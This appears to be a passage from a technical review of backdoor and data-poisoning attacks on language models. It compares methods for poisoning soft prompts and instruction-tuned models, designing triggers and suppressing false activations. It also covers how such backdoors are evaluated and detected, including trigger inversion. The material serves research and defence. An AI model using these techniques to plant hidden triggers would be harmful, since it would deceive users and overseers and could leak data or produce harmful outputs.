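Du and colleagues conclude that the trigger works in any meaningful text, whatever the task. The clear exception is IMDB with RoBERTa, at 31.1%. IMDB reviews are much longer than those in SST-2, so the cause may be the same problem Yang and colleagues had when they moved a trigger from short reviews to long ones.

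Most of the other high success rates come from prompts too inaccurate for anyone to keep. All these tasks have two labels, so an accuracy of 18% is far worse than guessing. About five in six emails in Lingspam are legitimate, so a filter that called nearly every email spam would score about 18%. If "spam" was also the attacker's label, such a prompt would give it with or without the trigger. Du and colleagues don't report how often the transferred prompts gave the attacker's label to texts without "cf", so it's unclear how much of this success is due to the backdoor.

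For abusive posts, a backdoored prompt trained on one collection of tweets was 80% to 83% accurate on another, about the same as clean prompts trained for that data, and the trigger still worked almost every time. So an attacker doesn't need the victim's data if the task is common enough for a similar public dataset to exist.

### Why small training sets make the attack harder

People often use soft prompts because they have very few labelled examples, a setting called few-shot training. A typical dataset has 16 examples per label, or 32 for a task with two labels, which is too few to include the hundreds of poisoned samples that PPT used.

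In *BadPrompt* (2022), Cai, Xu and colleagues ran four older attacks in this setting and found that they could produce either a working trigger or an accurate model, but rarely both. *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to poisoned examples unbalancing the labels. Suppose there are 16 positive and 16 negative reviews, and the attacker wants triggered reviews to be classified as positive. The attacker copies eight negative reviews, adds the trigger and labels them positive. The training set now has 24 examples labelled positive and 16 labelled negative, so a model that is unsure will tend to predict "positive". With five labels, copying half of the examples from each of the other four classes gives the attacker's label 48 examples, against 16 for every other label. A few hundred poisoned samples would barely shift the balance in a dataset of 60,000.

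A model that always answers "positive" has an attack success rate of 100%, because it labels every triggered negative review positive. Its clean accuracy on a balanced two-label test is 50%. Cai and colleagues measured nearly the same results on SST-2 for two of the older attacks, which both had a success rate of 100%, with clean accuracies of 51.3% and 50.9%. They confirm that these models gave only the attacker's label.

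One of these two was Yang and colleagues' attack on a single word's embedding. The original attack doesn't affect reviews without the trigger word, so the drop to 51% must come from how Cai and colleagues adapted it, perhaps because they trained other parts of the model at the same time. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original attack, though it is still good evidence that careless poisoning ruins a model trained on 32 examples.

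### Picking the trigger to suit the task

Cai and colleagues respond with BadPrompt, which uses triggers that a model can learn more easily because it already links them to the attacker's label. A meaningless word like "cf" starts with no link to any label, so a handful of poisoned samples must create one. BadPrompt takes short word combinations from training texts that already have the attacker's label, runs each through a clean model, and keeps those for which the model is most confident of that label.

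The model represents some of these candidates much like texts from other classes. If training ties such a phrase to "positive", the model may also label negative reviews with similar representations as positive. BadPrompt therefore computes the cosine similarity between each candidate's output vector and the average output vector of the texts that don't have the attacker's label, and keeps the candidates with the lowest similarity.

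Take a model that calls a text positive when the first number of its output vector is above zero. The average negative review has the vector $n$, and there are two candidate phrases, $a$ and $b$:

$$n = (-1, 2), \qquad a = (1, 2), \qquad b = (1, 0).$$

Both candidates have a first number of 1, so the model finds them equally positive. Their cosines with $n$ are

$$\cos(a,n) = \frac{-1+4}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = 0.6, \qquad \cos(b,n) = \frac{-1+0}{1\cdot\sqrt5} \approx -0.45.$$

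The filter drops $a$ and keeps $b$. Phrase $a$ has a large second number, as do the negative reviews, so a model trained to react to that number would misclassify many of those reviews.

With more than two labels, averaging the other classes can hide a candidate's similarity to one of them. If two other classes lie at $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, their average is $(1,0)$. A candidate at $(0,1)$ is at right angles to this average and looks safe, but its cosine with the first class is 0.89.

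BadPrompt's last step is to choose a trigger for each text, since a phrase that flips the model's label for one review may fail on another. Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice among 20 phrases, so BadPrompt scores each candidate and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then trains with the weighted average of the candidates' embeddings. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, ignoring the random noise that the method adds. For embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the average is $(0.73, 0.27)$, so the trigger used in training is a vector that doesn't match any word's embedding.

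The published formula for the scores has a puzzling feature. It joins the embedding of candidate $i$, $e_i$, to the embedding of the text, $e_x$, and takes the dot product with one trained vector $u$. Splitting $u$ into the parts $u_1$ and $u_2$ that meet each embedding gives

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{\,u_1\cdot e_i + u_2\cdot e_x}}{\sum_k e^{\,u_1\cdot e_k + u_2\cdot e_x}} = \frac{e^{\,u_1\cdot e_i}}{\sum_k e^{\,u_1\cdot e_k}}.$$

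In Cai and colleagues' formula, the text contributes the same amount to every candidate trigger's score, so its contribution cancels. As written, the method gives every text the same weights and learns only which candidates work well in general. This doesn't match their description of a trigger chosen for each text, though their program may compute the scores differently.

### What BadPrompt achieved

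Cai and colleagues used RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per label. They tested five datasets, four with two labels and one with six. They trained prompts with two similar methods, P-tuning and DART, and repeated each experiment with five differently sampled training sets. With DART on SST-2, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the attacked model's accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 93.5% for a clean model. On three of the datasets, two poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 97%.

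They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results with DART on two sets of film reviews:

| Version | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 attack success | MR accuracy | MR attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 92.0% | 97.1% | 87.2% | 97.1% |
| Without the cosine filter | 87.2% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 74.4% |
| Top-ranked candidate for every text | 90.0% | 97.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
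| Random candidate | 89.3% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 82.0% |

The filter improved both measures. With DART, it raised accuracy most on the six-label dataset, from 68.1% to 85.5%, so averaging over several classes did little harm in practice. The evidence for the learned choice of trigger is mixed. On SST-2 it did no better than always using the top-ranked candidate, while on MR it added 25 points. These results could come from learning which phrases work well overall, so they don't show that different texts need different triggers.

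How well a simple attack works in few-shot training also depends on the training method. With DART, a plain rare-word attack left the model 17 to 23 points less accurate than BadPrompt did. With P-tuning, the same attack came within four points of BadPrompt in both accuracy and attack success on three of the five datasets.

Cai and colleagues give no attack success rate for their clean models, so one can't tell how much of BadPrompt's success comes from the backdoor. BadPrompt selects phrases that a clean model already associates with the attacker's label, so some of them would probably change a clean model's answers too. Xu and colleagues used a search to find phrases that changed about half of the correct answers of an unmodified RoBERTa-large.

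BadPrompt's training changes the model's weights along with the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so BadPrompt also isn't strictly a poisoned prompt. The victim has to accept a changed model, and removing the prompt may not remove the backdoor. A victim who had the original model could detect the change by comparing the two files.

### Sixteen examples and a frozen model

With TrojFSP, called TrojFST in an earlier version, Zheng and colleagues aimed to poison only the prompt using 16 examples per label, which neither earlier attack had done. The trigger is also less visible because it is an unusual sentence structure rather than a word. For example, "The film is quite funny" becomes "Quite funny, the film is."

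A straightforward attempt on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large had a success rate of 94.1% but an accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 78.1% for a clean prompt. TrojFSP makes three changes. It begins with the surplus of examples for the attacker's label, which it removes by giving the clean examples with that label less weight. If $n$ is the number of labels, $\alpha$ the share of each other class that the attacker copies and poisons, and $\beta$ the weight of the clean examples with the attacker's label, the classes balance when

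$$\beta + \alpha\,(n-1) = 1.$$

In the example with two labels, eight poisoned copies mean $\alpha = 0.5$, so $\beta$ must be 0.5 too. The 16 clean positive reviews then count as eight, so the total is 16 again. With five labels and the same $\beta$, the attacker can poison only two examples from each of the other four classes. This change raised accuracy to 68.3%, but attack success fell to 81.4%.

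Zheng and colleagues next changed the attack to reduce overfitting. A prompt of 20 vectors for RoBERTa-large has 20,480 numbers, easily enough to memorise 32 reviews, and the error on new reviews was 50% to 85% higher than on the training set. They therefore put the backdoor into the single vector that matters least for the task and kept the other 19 clean. Accuracy rose to 75.1% and attack success to 93.5%. When they varied the number of poisoned vectors in the finished attack, the trigger worked at least 99% of the time with any number from 1 to 20, while accuracy fell from 77.5% with one to 64.2% with all 20. Du and colleagues had found that extra vectors help to carry a backdoor, but with so little data they mostly reduced accuracy.

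The last change concerns attention. In the straightforward attack, the model paid about as much attention to the poisoned prompt without the trigger as with it. Zheng and colleagues added a term to the error that, for one text, is roughly

$$A(\text{text without trigger}) - A(\text{text with trigger}),$$

where $A$ is the strongest attention between the poisoned vector and the text. Training lowers the difference by making the model ignore the vector in ordinary texts and use it when the trigger appears. This brought accuracy to 77.5% and attack success to 99.3%. It also gives some insight into how a fixed prompt can follow a conditional rule, since the vector is always present but the model can largely ignore it until the trigger appears.

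Across five datasets and three models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, TrojFSP's success rate was between 97.3% and 99.9%, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Zheng and colleagues also reran the older attacks with a frozen RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per label. On SST-2, PPT had an accuracy of 70.5% and a success rate of 90.1%. BadPrompt fell to 68.0% and 86.1%, far below its results when it could change the weights. This supports the view that much of BadPrompt's strength came from changing the weights, although a competing team adapted it to a setting it wasn't designed for and may not have gotten its best results.

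TrojFSP preserves nearly all of the prompt's usefulness, but a prompt trained on so few examples isn't very useful even when clean, which makes the attack less of a threat. With the model frozen, a clean prompt trained on 16 examples per label reached 78.1% on SST-2, while Cai and colleagues' clean model, with trained weights, reached 93.5%. On the five-label task, clean prompts were right about a third of the time.

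Zheng and colleagues tried one defence, which removes the prompt vectors that seem least important. It reduced attack success from 99.3% to 40.9% on RoBERTa-large and lowered accuracy by about four points. On T5 the trigger still worked 53.1% of the time.

### Training the trigger and the prompt together

PPT fixes the trigger first and trains a prompt to fit it. In BadPrompt, the attacker chooses among phrases taken from the training texts. *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) searches for the trigger while training the prompt. It adjusts the prompt to do its task, looks for trigger tokens that work well with that prompt, and repeats. It shortlists tokens much as AutoPrompt does and then tests the shortlist.

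Yao and colleagues also replace the single target label with a set of target words. To build the set, they collect words to which the model already assigns high probability at the blank and leave out those that stand for real labels. When a review contains the trigger, the model predicts a word from this set, which is easier to elicit than an arbitrary word. Using a set makes the attack less specific, because any word in it counts as a success. They don't report how often a clean prompt leads to one of these words.

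The method works on both text prompts and soft prompts, so the two can be compared. With LLaMA-7B on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the trigger worked 93.2% of the time with a text prompt and 100% of the time with either kind of soft prompt. With BERT on SST-2, the trigger always worked in both forms, but accuracy was 76.1% with the poisoned text prompt and 90.7% with a poisoned soft prompt. The soft prompts therefore combined the task and the backdoor better than the text prompts did. However, the text prompts had only four tokens, while the soft prompts had 10 to 32 vectors, so length may explain part of the difference.

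Yao and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest because it stayed below 10% on every dataset. The loss was smaller for soft prompts than for text prompts. Still, a loss close to 10% would be much larger than any that Du and colleagues found for BERT or RoBERTa.

### Do people load other people's prompts?

All of these attacks require the victim to use a prompt that someone else trained. But soft prompts are popular because they take little compute to train, and a user with data and a model can train their own. Doing so avoids the risk of a poisoned prompt, though the frozen model may still contain a backdoor, as in the attack that Wei and colleagues describe.

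The four papers describe two scenarios. Du et al. assume that people load shared prompts, and cite OpenPrompt, a toolkit that lets them do this. Cai et al. and Zheng et al. assume that a user sends a small dataset to a company and gets back a trained model or prompt. Yao et al. mention both outsourcing and a prompt marketplace, but the marketplace they cite, PromptBase, sells prompts written in words, which a buyer can read. None of the papers measures how often people share or buy soft prompts.

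More recent evidence suggests that people rarely share soft prompts. Most people who share small add-ons for models use LoRA, which trains a few extra numbers inside the model's layers and leaves the original weights frozen. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) sampled 20,834 descriptions of shared models that mention exactly one method for training such add-ons. LoRA was the method in 20,509 of them (98.4%), and all the alternatives, including every type of soft prompt, accounted for the other 325. The count depends on what people write in their descriptions, and Hugging Face calls its estimates imperfect, but only an enormous error could hide widespread sharing of soft prompts.

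Software support for soft prompts is also limited. vLLM could once load a trained soft prompt from a file. According to documentation from Red Hat, which distributes vLLM, the developers have removed this feature, and the old setting no longer has any effect. Operators who enable embedding inputs can still supply the vectors directly. Hugging Face's main model library can load LoRA files by itself, but its guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning refers users of soft prompts to a separate library.

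People do download files from strangers. In its review of open models for spring 2026, Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Li and colleagues note that users download LoRA files and use them immediately, without institutional review, and that a backdoor is hard to find by inspecting the weights. They describe an attack that added backdoors to six public LoRA files without access to the original training data. An attacker who wants to reach many people through a small shared file would therefore do better with LoRA than with a soft prompt.

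The usual protections apply to both kinds of file. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends digital signatures, file fingerprints and records of where a file came from. These can show whether someone altered a prompt after its publisher released it, but they don't help if the publisher is the attacker. Filters that look for suspicious text don't help much either. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a soft prompt acts on the embedding layer, which makes it harder to defend against with ordinary security methods.

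Outsourced training is harder to dismiss because it leaves no public trace to count. But the few-shot setting seems somewhat artificial here. If the task is common, a dishonest company could add public data to the customer's 32 examples and avoid most of the difficulties that BadPrompt and TrojFSP address. The setting is more realistic for an unusual task with no public data.

The customer with little data is also least able to check the result. Suppose they keep another 32 labelled examples for testing and the prompt's true accuracy is 80%. Chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 14 points in either direction, so the customer could easily miss any of the losses that Zheng and colleagues report. To find the backdoor itself, the customer would have to test the prompt with the trigger, which they don't know.

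## How activation and false activation are tested

Attack success rate measures how often a backdoor activates when the trigger is present, but not how often it activates by mistake. Clean accuracy can reveal only some of these false activations, because the texts in a standard test set rarely contain anything close to the trigger. A backdoor can therefore score almost perfectly on both measures and still activate whenever a user writes something similar to the trigger.

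### Part of a trigger

In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed this with a whole-sentence trigger. Some attackers prefer sentences because rare words are easy to filter out. Yang and colleagues deleted each word of a text in turn and used GPT-2 to measure how surprising the remaining text was. Deleting a rare trigger word such as "cf" makes the text much less surprising. This filter found rare-word triggers in 98% to 100% of reviews and about 70% of abusive posts, but it found trigger sentences at most 1.2% of the time.

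One problem with using a natural sentence as a trigger is that parts of it can also appear in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues trained BERT to give the attacker's label to film reviews containing a 14-word sentence about watching the movie "with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They then replaced this sentence with shorter ones. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's label to reviews that should have received the other one.

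| Inserted sentence | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The full trigger | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model, so the usual two measures gave no hint of the problem.

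To measure it, Yang and colleagues introduced the false triggered rate. For a phrase $S$ that is not the trigger, and an attacker's label $t$, it is

$$\text{FTR}(S) = \frac{\text{number of texts } x \text{ with } y \neq t \text{ and } f(x+S) = t}{\text{number of texts } x \text{ with } y \neq t},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $f(x+S)$ is the model's label after someone inserts $S$. The rate for a trigger as a whole is the average over its parts. Later papers report the same measure, including the one on EmbedX.

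Yang and colleagues insert $S$ into every eligible text because few test texts already contain it, and because this lets them compare different phrases on the same texts. The false triggered rate therefore doesn't reflect how often people write the phrase. If one review in a thousand contains a phrase with a rate of 94%, the phrase causes about 940 false activations in a million reviews.

The average also depends on which parts one tests. There are 16,382 ways to keep some but not all of 14 words. Yang and colleagues used five phrases that people might write, and found that adding more phrases barely changed the average. But an average can't show that one phrase works 94% of the time and another 40%.

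They suggest that attention explains the false activations. In the last layer of the backdoored model, the classification token attended almost entirely to the trigger sentence rather than the review. Even part of the sentence drew enough attention to decide the label.

### Training on negative examples

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding negative examples, which contain part of the trigger and keep their correct label. Suppose the trigger is the three words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and the attacker wants the label "positive". The training set then includes:

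- unfavourable reviews with all three words, labelled positive
- unfavourable reviews with only two of the words, labelled negative
- favourable reviews with only two of the words, labelled positive

The last group is included to help prevent a second backdoor. If every review with "friends" and "cinema" had a negative label, the model could learn that this pair means "negative".

As in their earlier attack on a single word, Yang and colleagues changed only the embeddings of the trigger words. Negative examples greatly reduced the average false triggered rate on all five datasets:

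| Dataset | False triggered rate, sentence | False triggered rate, three words with negative examples | Attack success, three words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 63.85% | 8.35% | 95.66% |
| Amazon reviews | 55.23% | 4.11% | 99.98% |
| Yelp reviews | 72.02% | 5.50% | 97.18% |
| Abusive tweets | 88.00% | 8.89% | 99.97% |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.23% | 10.27% | 98.50% |

Much of what remains may be ordinary error, since the clean IMDB model also gave the attacker's label to 6% or 7% of reviews with an inserted phrase.

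However, the new backdoor responds to any sentence that contains all three words. Yang and colleagues tried four such sentences, each of which worked about 96% of the time, and they count this as an advantage because the attacker can vary the wording. But people who review films also write about going to the cinema with friends at the weekend. Their reviews would activate the backdoor, and the false triggered rate would not include these activations because the reviews contain the complete trigger.

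Requiring several words also makes the backdoor easier to disrupt. If a defence changes each word independently with a probability of 30%, a single trigger word survives 70% of the time, but three trigger words all survive only 34% of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, replaced 30% of the words in each comment with synonyms, skipping very common words. This lowered the attack's success rate from 99.18% to 22.68% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Deleting one letter from 30% of the words lowered the success rate to 34.05%.

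The three words were also less durable than a trigger sentence in one of three retraining tests. When Yang and colleagues poisoned a model on Yelp reviews and then retrained it on clean IMDB reviews, the words worked only 40.21% of the time, compared with 96.01% for the sentence.

### Counting insertions

Later in 2021, Shen and colleagues also criticised the attack success rate because it depends on how many copies of the trigger word the researcher inserts. In their attack with fixed output vectors, one copy could be too weak to change the label of a long email, while several could overwhelm a tweet.

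They instead count the smallest number of insertions $E$, at random places, that changes the label. They also compute the share of the text's characters that these insertions take up:

$$S = \frac{E \cdot \text{length of trigger}}{\text{length of text}}.$$

In a text of 200 characters, a two-letter trigger that needs three insertions takes up 3% of the text, while an eleven-letter trigger that needs one takes up 5.5%. The short trigger is weaker but less visible. A combined score, $1/(E \cdot S)$, where $E$ is the number of insertions and $S$ is the share of the text they take up, is about 11 for the short trigger and 18 for the long one. The long trigger scores better because $E$ counts twice, once directly and once through $S$.

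The number of insertions alone can make a trigger look weak on long texts, so it is most useful alongside the share of the text that the insertions take up. In Lingspam, whose emails average 884 words, Shen and colleagues' triggers needed an average of 6.2 insertions, which took up only 0.9% of the text. In the short reviews of SST-2, one insertion was enough and took up 2.5%.

Counting the insertions a trigger needs can also make it look weaker than its success rate does. The strongest trigger symbol in Zhang and colleagues' released model nearly always worked with one insertion at the start of the text, but it needed 4.4 insertions on average when Shen and colleagues inserted it at random places. Its effect probably depended heavily on its position.

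Neither measure covers false activation directly. But a trigger that works after one insertion will work the first time a user happens to write it, whereas one that needs four insertions is unlikely to activate by accident.

### Subtracting the clean model's rate

An attacker can also use a style as the trigger, for example by rewriting a review as a poem. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, a different team from the one that counted insertions, found that such attacks owed much of their success to something other than the backdoor. They trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same inputs with the trigger. Their measure is the attack success rate difference:

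$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned model}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean model}}\right|.$$

The first four rows below are their results for BERT. The last two come from the same subtraction for PPT, the poisoned prompt that Du and colleagues trained for BERT, using their results for clean prompts.

| Trigger | Task | Clean | Poisoned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word | SST-2 film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
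| Sentence structure | SST-2 film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Poetic style | SST-2 film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |
| "cf" with PPT | SST-2 film reviews | 10.51% | 100% | 89.49 |
| "cf" with PPT | RTE sentence pairs | 35.61% | 100% | 64.39 |

On hate speech, rewriting the text as a poem accounted for almost all of the attack's success, and the backdoor added 1.49 points. Shen, Jiang and colleagues say clean models fail on such texts because some are unlike anything in the training data and others changed meaning when they were rewritten, so the attacker's label is now correct.

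Subtracting the clean prompt's rate supports PPT's original claim on film reviews, where the backdoor caused nearly all of the attack's success. The trigger was just as reliable on RTE, but no backdoor could have added more than 64.39 points to the clean prompt's rate there. The difference is therefore best read alongside the attack success rate.

### When the trigger is an ordinary question

ProAttack, which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, shows most clearly why near-miss inputs matter. Its trigger is a written prompt that a user might well type, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?"

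An attacker who wants the label "positive" puts the trigger question in front of some favourable reviews and a different prompt in front of all the others. Every label is correct, which makes this a clean-label attack, so a person checking the labels would find no errors. Because the question appears only with favourable reviews, the model learns to answer "positive" whenever the question is present. On SST-2, with the base version of BERT, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 91.68%, about the same as for a clean model. Zhao, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy in three ways and attack success in one, but didn't test prompts that resemble the trigger.

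Xie, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, did. They trained the same attack on the same task and then changed the question:

| Prompt | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trigger | 11.20% | 99.78% |
| "The sentiment of the following sentence?" | 10.76% | 93.86% |
| "What is the sentiment of the sentence?" | 11.03% | 99.01% |
| "Analyze the sentiment of the following sentence" | 10.77% | 96.60% |
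| "Is the sentiment of the following sentence?" | 6.36% | 77.52% |

A user who typed any of these questions would see the model call nearly every review positive, and would soon notice that it was broken. Xie and colleagues report average false triggered rates for BERT of 76% to 93% across three datasets. The 76%, for SST-2, is hard to reconcile with their table, because they say they averaged the three highest rates, which would give 96%. With either figure, the attack is far less precise than one would expect from its success rate.

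Near-miss inputs matter in practice because people share written prompts. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* quotes Zhao Shuai, who led the work on ProAttack, as saying that users often adopt public prompt templates. Some of those users will surely edit the wording, and each edit creates a near-miss input.

Negative examples work less well here than in Yang and colleagues' attack. Xie and colleagues found that negative examples kept the false triggered rate below 15% when the attacker poisoned up to 5% of the data, but when the attacker poisoned 2% or less, the trigger worked only about 20% of the time. Because the labels are correct, the model can learn "positive" from the review and has little need to use the prompt. Negative examples then weaken the link between the label and each part of the prompt.

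To avoid this trade-off, Xie and colleagues poison the favourable reviews that a clean model scores as least favourable, so that the prompt is an easier clue to the label than the review itself. They also search for a prompt that already inclines the model towards the attacker's label. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack always worked on SST-2 and had a false triggered rate of 7.6%, lower than the 10.1% for a clean model. But a prompt chosen for its bias may also push a clean model towards the attacker's label. Xie and colleagues give one clean rate for each dataset rather than one for each trigger, so it's unclear how much of the success comes from the backdoor.

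Help Net Security also reports that in later tests, ProAttack succeeded much less often when the victim trained only a small number of parameters, with LoRA or prompt tuning. In PPT, by contrast, training a soft prompt alone produced a nearly perfect backdoor, probably because PPT's poisoned samples had wrong labels, which a model can only fit by using the trigger.

### Two keys in two places

People usually give a large language model an instruction and a text to apply it to. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one trigger word in each. The backdoor should activate only when the instruction contains the first word and the text contains the second. Neither part then looks very unusual, and users are less likely to enter both words by accident.

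Their method, CBA, adds a third term to the usual two-part objective. Slightly simplified, the new term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{some keys}}\, L\big(f(x^{-};\theta), y\big),$$

where $x^{-}$ contains some of the keys but not all, and $y$ is still the correct answer. If each of $n$ keys has a fixed place, there are $2^n - 2$ ways to include some but not all. That makes two kinds of negative example for two keys, six for three keys and 30 for five, so long combinations soon become hard to train.

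Even with only two trigger words, training on two kinds of negative example didn't prevent false activation. The model still gave the attacker's answer when both words were in the instruction or both were in the text, although it had never seen either arrangement in training. Huang and colleagues therefore added negative examples of both arrangements, and a third kind with the two words swapped. They then tested seven near misses, two of which were not in the training data.

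The table shows results for a task in which the model names the emotion in a message and the attacker wants it to answer "joy". The percentages in the headings are the shares of the training set that the attacker used for samples with the full trigger.

| In the instruction | In the text | Used in training | LLaMA-7B, 3% | LLaMA-30B, 1% |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | B | Yes (full trigger) | 100% | 50.77% |
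| A | – | Yes | 1.30% | 0.55% |
| – | B | Yes | 1.70% | 39.38% |
| A and B | – | Yes | 2.06% | 7.91% |
| – | A and B | Yes | 1.62% | 39.26% |
| B | A | Yes | 1.07% | 4.51% |
| B | – | No | 0.87% | 5.30% |
| – | A | No | 0.91% | 0.43% |

The smaller model learned the rule almost perfectly and applied it to the two arrangements it hadn't seen. The larger one, with fewer poisoned samples, mostly learned that B in the text means "joy", and adding A to the instruction raised the rate by only 11 points. Its success rate was 96.5% with 3% poisoned samples, fell to 50.3% with 5%, and reached 100% with 10%, where every false triggered rate was below 1.2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes learns too much from the negative examples and learns to ignore the keys entirely.

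The attacker needs more data than the stated 3%, which covers only the samples with the full trigger. Each of the five kinds of negative example adds the same number of samples again, so the total is equivalent to 18% of the training set. When Huang and colleagues halved the number of negative examples for GPT-J, the false triggered rate for A alone in the instruction rose from 3.4% to 35.1%.

In the clean-model baseline, an unpoisoned LLaMA-7B answered "joy" for 16.5% of the messages with both keys. Some of these answers may have been correct, because Huang and colleagues exclude joyful messages from the false triggered rate, but their definition of the attack success rate does not exclude them.

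### Which near misses to test

Attacks vary widely in how much of the trigger the model needs. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), one word of a three-word trigger worked 20.94% of the time on SST-2, compared with 99.23% for the whole phrase. *BadEngram* (2026), which plants a backdoor in a model's memory component, reports a success rate of 79.75% with only the first five tokens of the trigger, but about 0.1% with all the tokens in reverse or shuffled order. CBA's first version was less sensitive to the position of the trigger words.

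Near misses can also include different words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could make backdoored models answer harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found no such problem in their poisoning experiments, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. They tested similar-looking but distinct triggers and measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of these inputs on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high even though the training data contained no near misses. Researchers can't tell in advance which near misses will activate a backdoor, so they have to test several kinds.

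If a trigger combines conditions, it makes sense to test every combination. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when the input starts with "cf" and exceeds a certain length. This gives four cases (both conditions, either one alone, or neither), and only inputs that meet both conditions should produce the attacker's output. The attacker has to train on all four cases, because otherwise the model tends to rely on "cf" and neglect length.

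### A full test

A full test of a classifier needs four groups of inputs, all from classes other than the attacker's:

- inputs without the trigger or anything like it, to measure ordinary errors
- the same inputs with the full trigger, to measure attack success
- near-miss inputs with missing, reordered, misplaced or reworded parts
- real texts in which people used the trigger word for their own reasons

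Researchers should run every group through the backdoored model and through a clean model trained the same way. Without the clean model, they can't tell a false activation from an ordinary mistake. A false activation also differs from a detector's false alarm, in which a defence flags a harmless model or input.

Researchers often neglect the last group because they choose triggers that people rarely write. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) at least checks this, by counting candidate words in three large collections of chats and choosing one that is rare in all of them. Such a count can be used to estimate accidental activations. If one query in 10,000 contains the trigger word by chance and the trigger works 99% of the time, a million queries lead to 99 accidental activations. This estimate assumes that the word works as well in natural sentences as in test inputs where a researcher inserted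 it, and only a test on real texts can show whether it does.

A backdoor with a rare trigger can also activate when the trigger is absent. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), models trained with short medical phrases as triggers showed the hidden behaviour on 28% to 29% of inputs without the phrase. The rate was 0% to 18% for longer triggers that resembled formatted instructions, although some of their parts were more common. The paper suggests that length matters more than rarity but does not establish why.

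### What a small rate amounts to

A false activation rate of 1% may sound low, but its effect depends on how rarely the attacker uses the trigger. Suppose a model receives a million clean queries and 100 queries with the trigger, which works 99% of the time. The expected numbers are

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000 \text{ false activations}, \qquad 100 \times 0.99 = 99 \text{ intended ones}.$$

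Fewer than one in 100 activations is then intended. Someone who reviewed a random sample of the model's outputs could find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. A conspicuous output, such as a malicious link, is easier to notice than a wrong label, which looks like any other mistake.

Rates of this size occur in practice. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make models with tool access leak private data. Backdoors with one-word triggers activated falsely on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general queries, depending on the model. Two-word triggers reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3%, and triggers of four or five words to 0.1%. Even 0.1% would mean 1,000 false activations in a million queries, about ten times the number of intended ones in the example. Because the queries were a general sample, they represent ordinary use better than inserted fragments do, but probably few of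 them were near misses.

Small rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is $p$ and the test queries are independent, the chance of no false activations in 1,000 trials is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

If a backdoor has no false activations in $n$ trials, the true rate of false activation could still be as high as about $3/n$. For 1,000 trials, that is about 0.3%, or 3,000 false activations in a million queries. Showing that a backdoor causes at most ten in a million would take about 300,000 trials without a false activation. The $3/n$ limit holds only for queries like those in the test, so a test on 1,000 film reviews provides little evidence about emails.

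## Recovering an attacker's vectors from a model, 2023

All the tests in the previous section require the tester to know the trigger. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone which word activates it. Trigger inversion uses only the model to search for an input that activates a backdoor. Wei and colleagues' LMSanitator instead searches for the fixed output vector that the trigger produces, which proved much easier to find than the trigger.

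### Why it is hard to search for a word

Trigger inversion began with image models. A defender adds a small change to many pictures and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model gives all of them the same label. In a text model, the same procedure adjusts a token embedding and usually ends at a vector that matches no word. Such a vector is poor evidence of a backdoor, because an extreme enough vector can also disturb a clean model.

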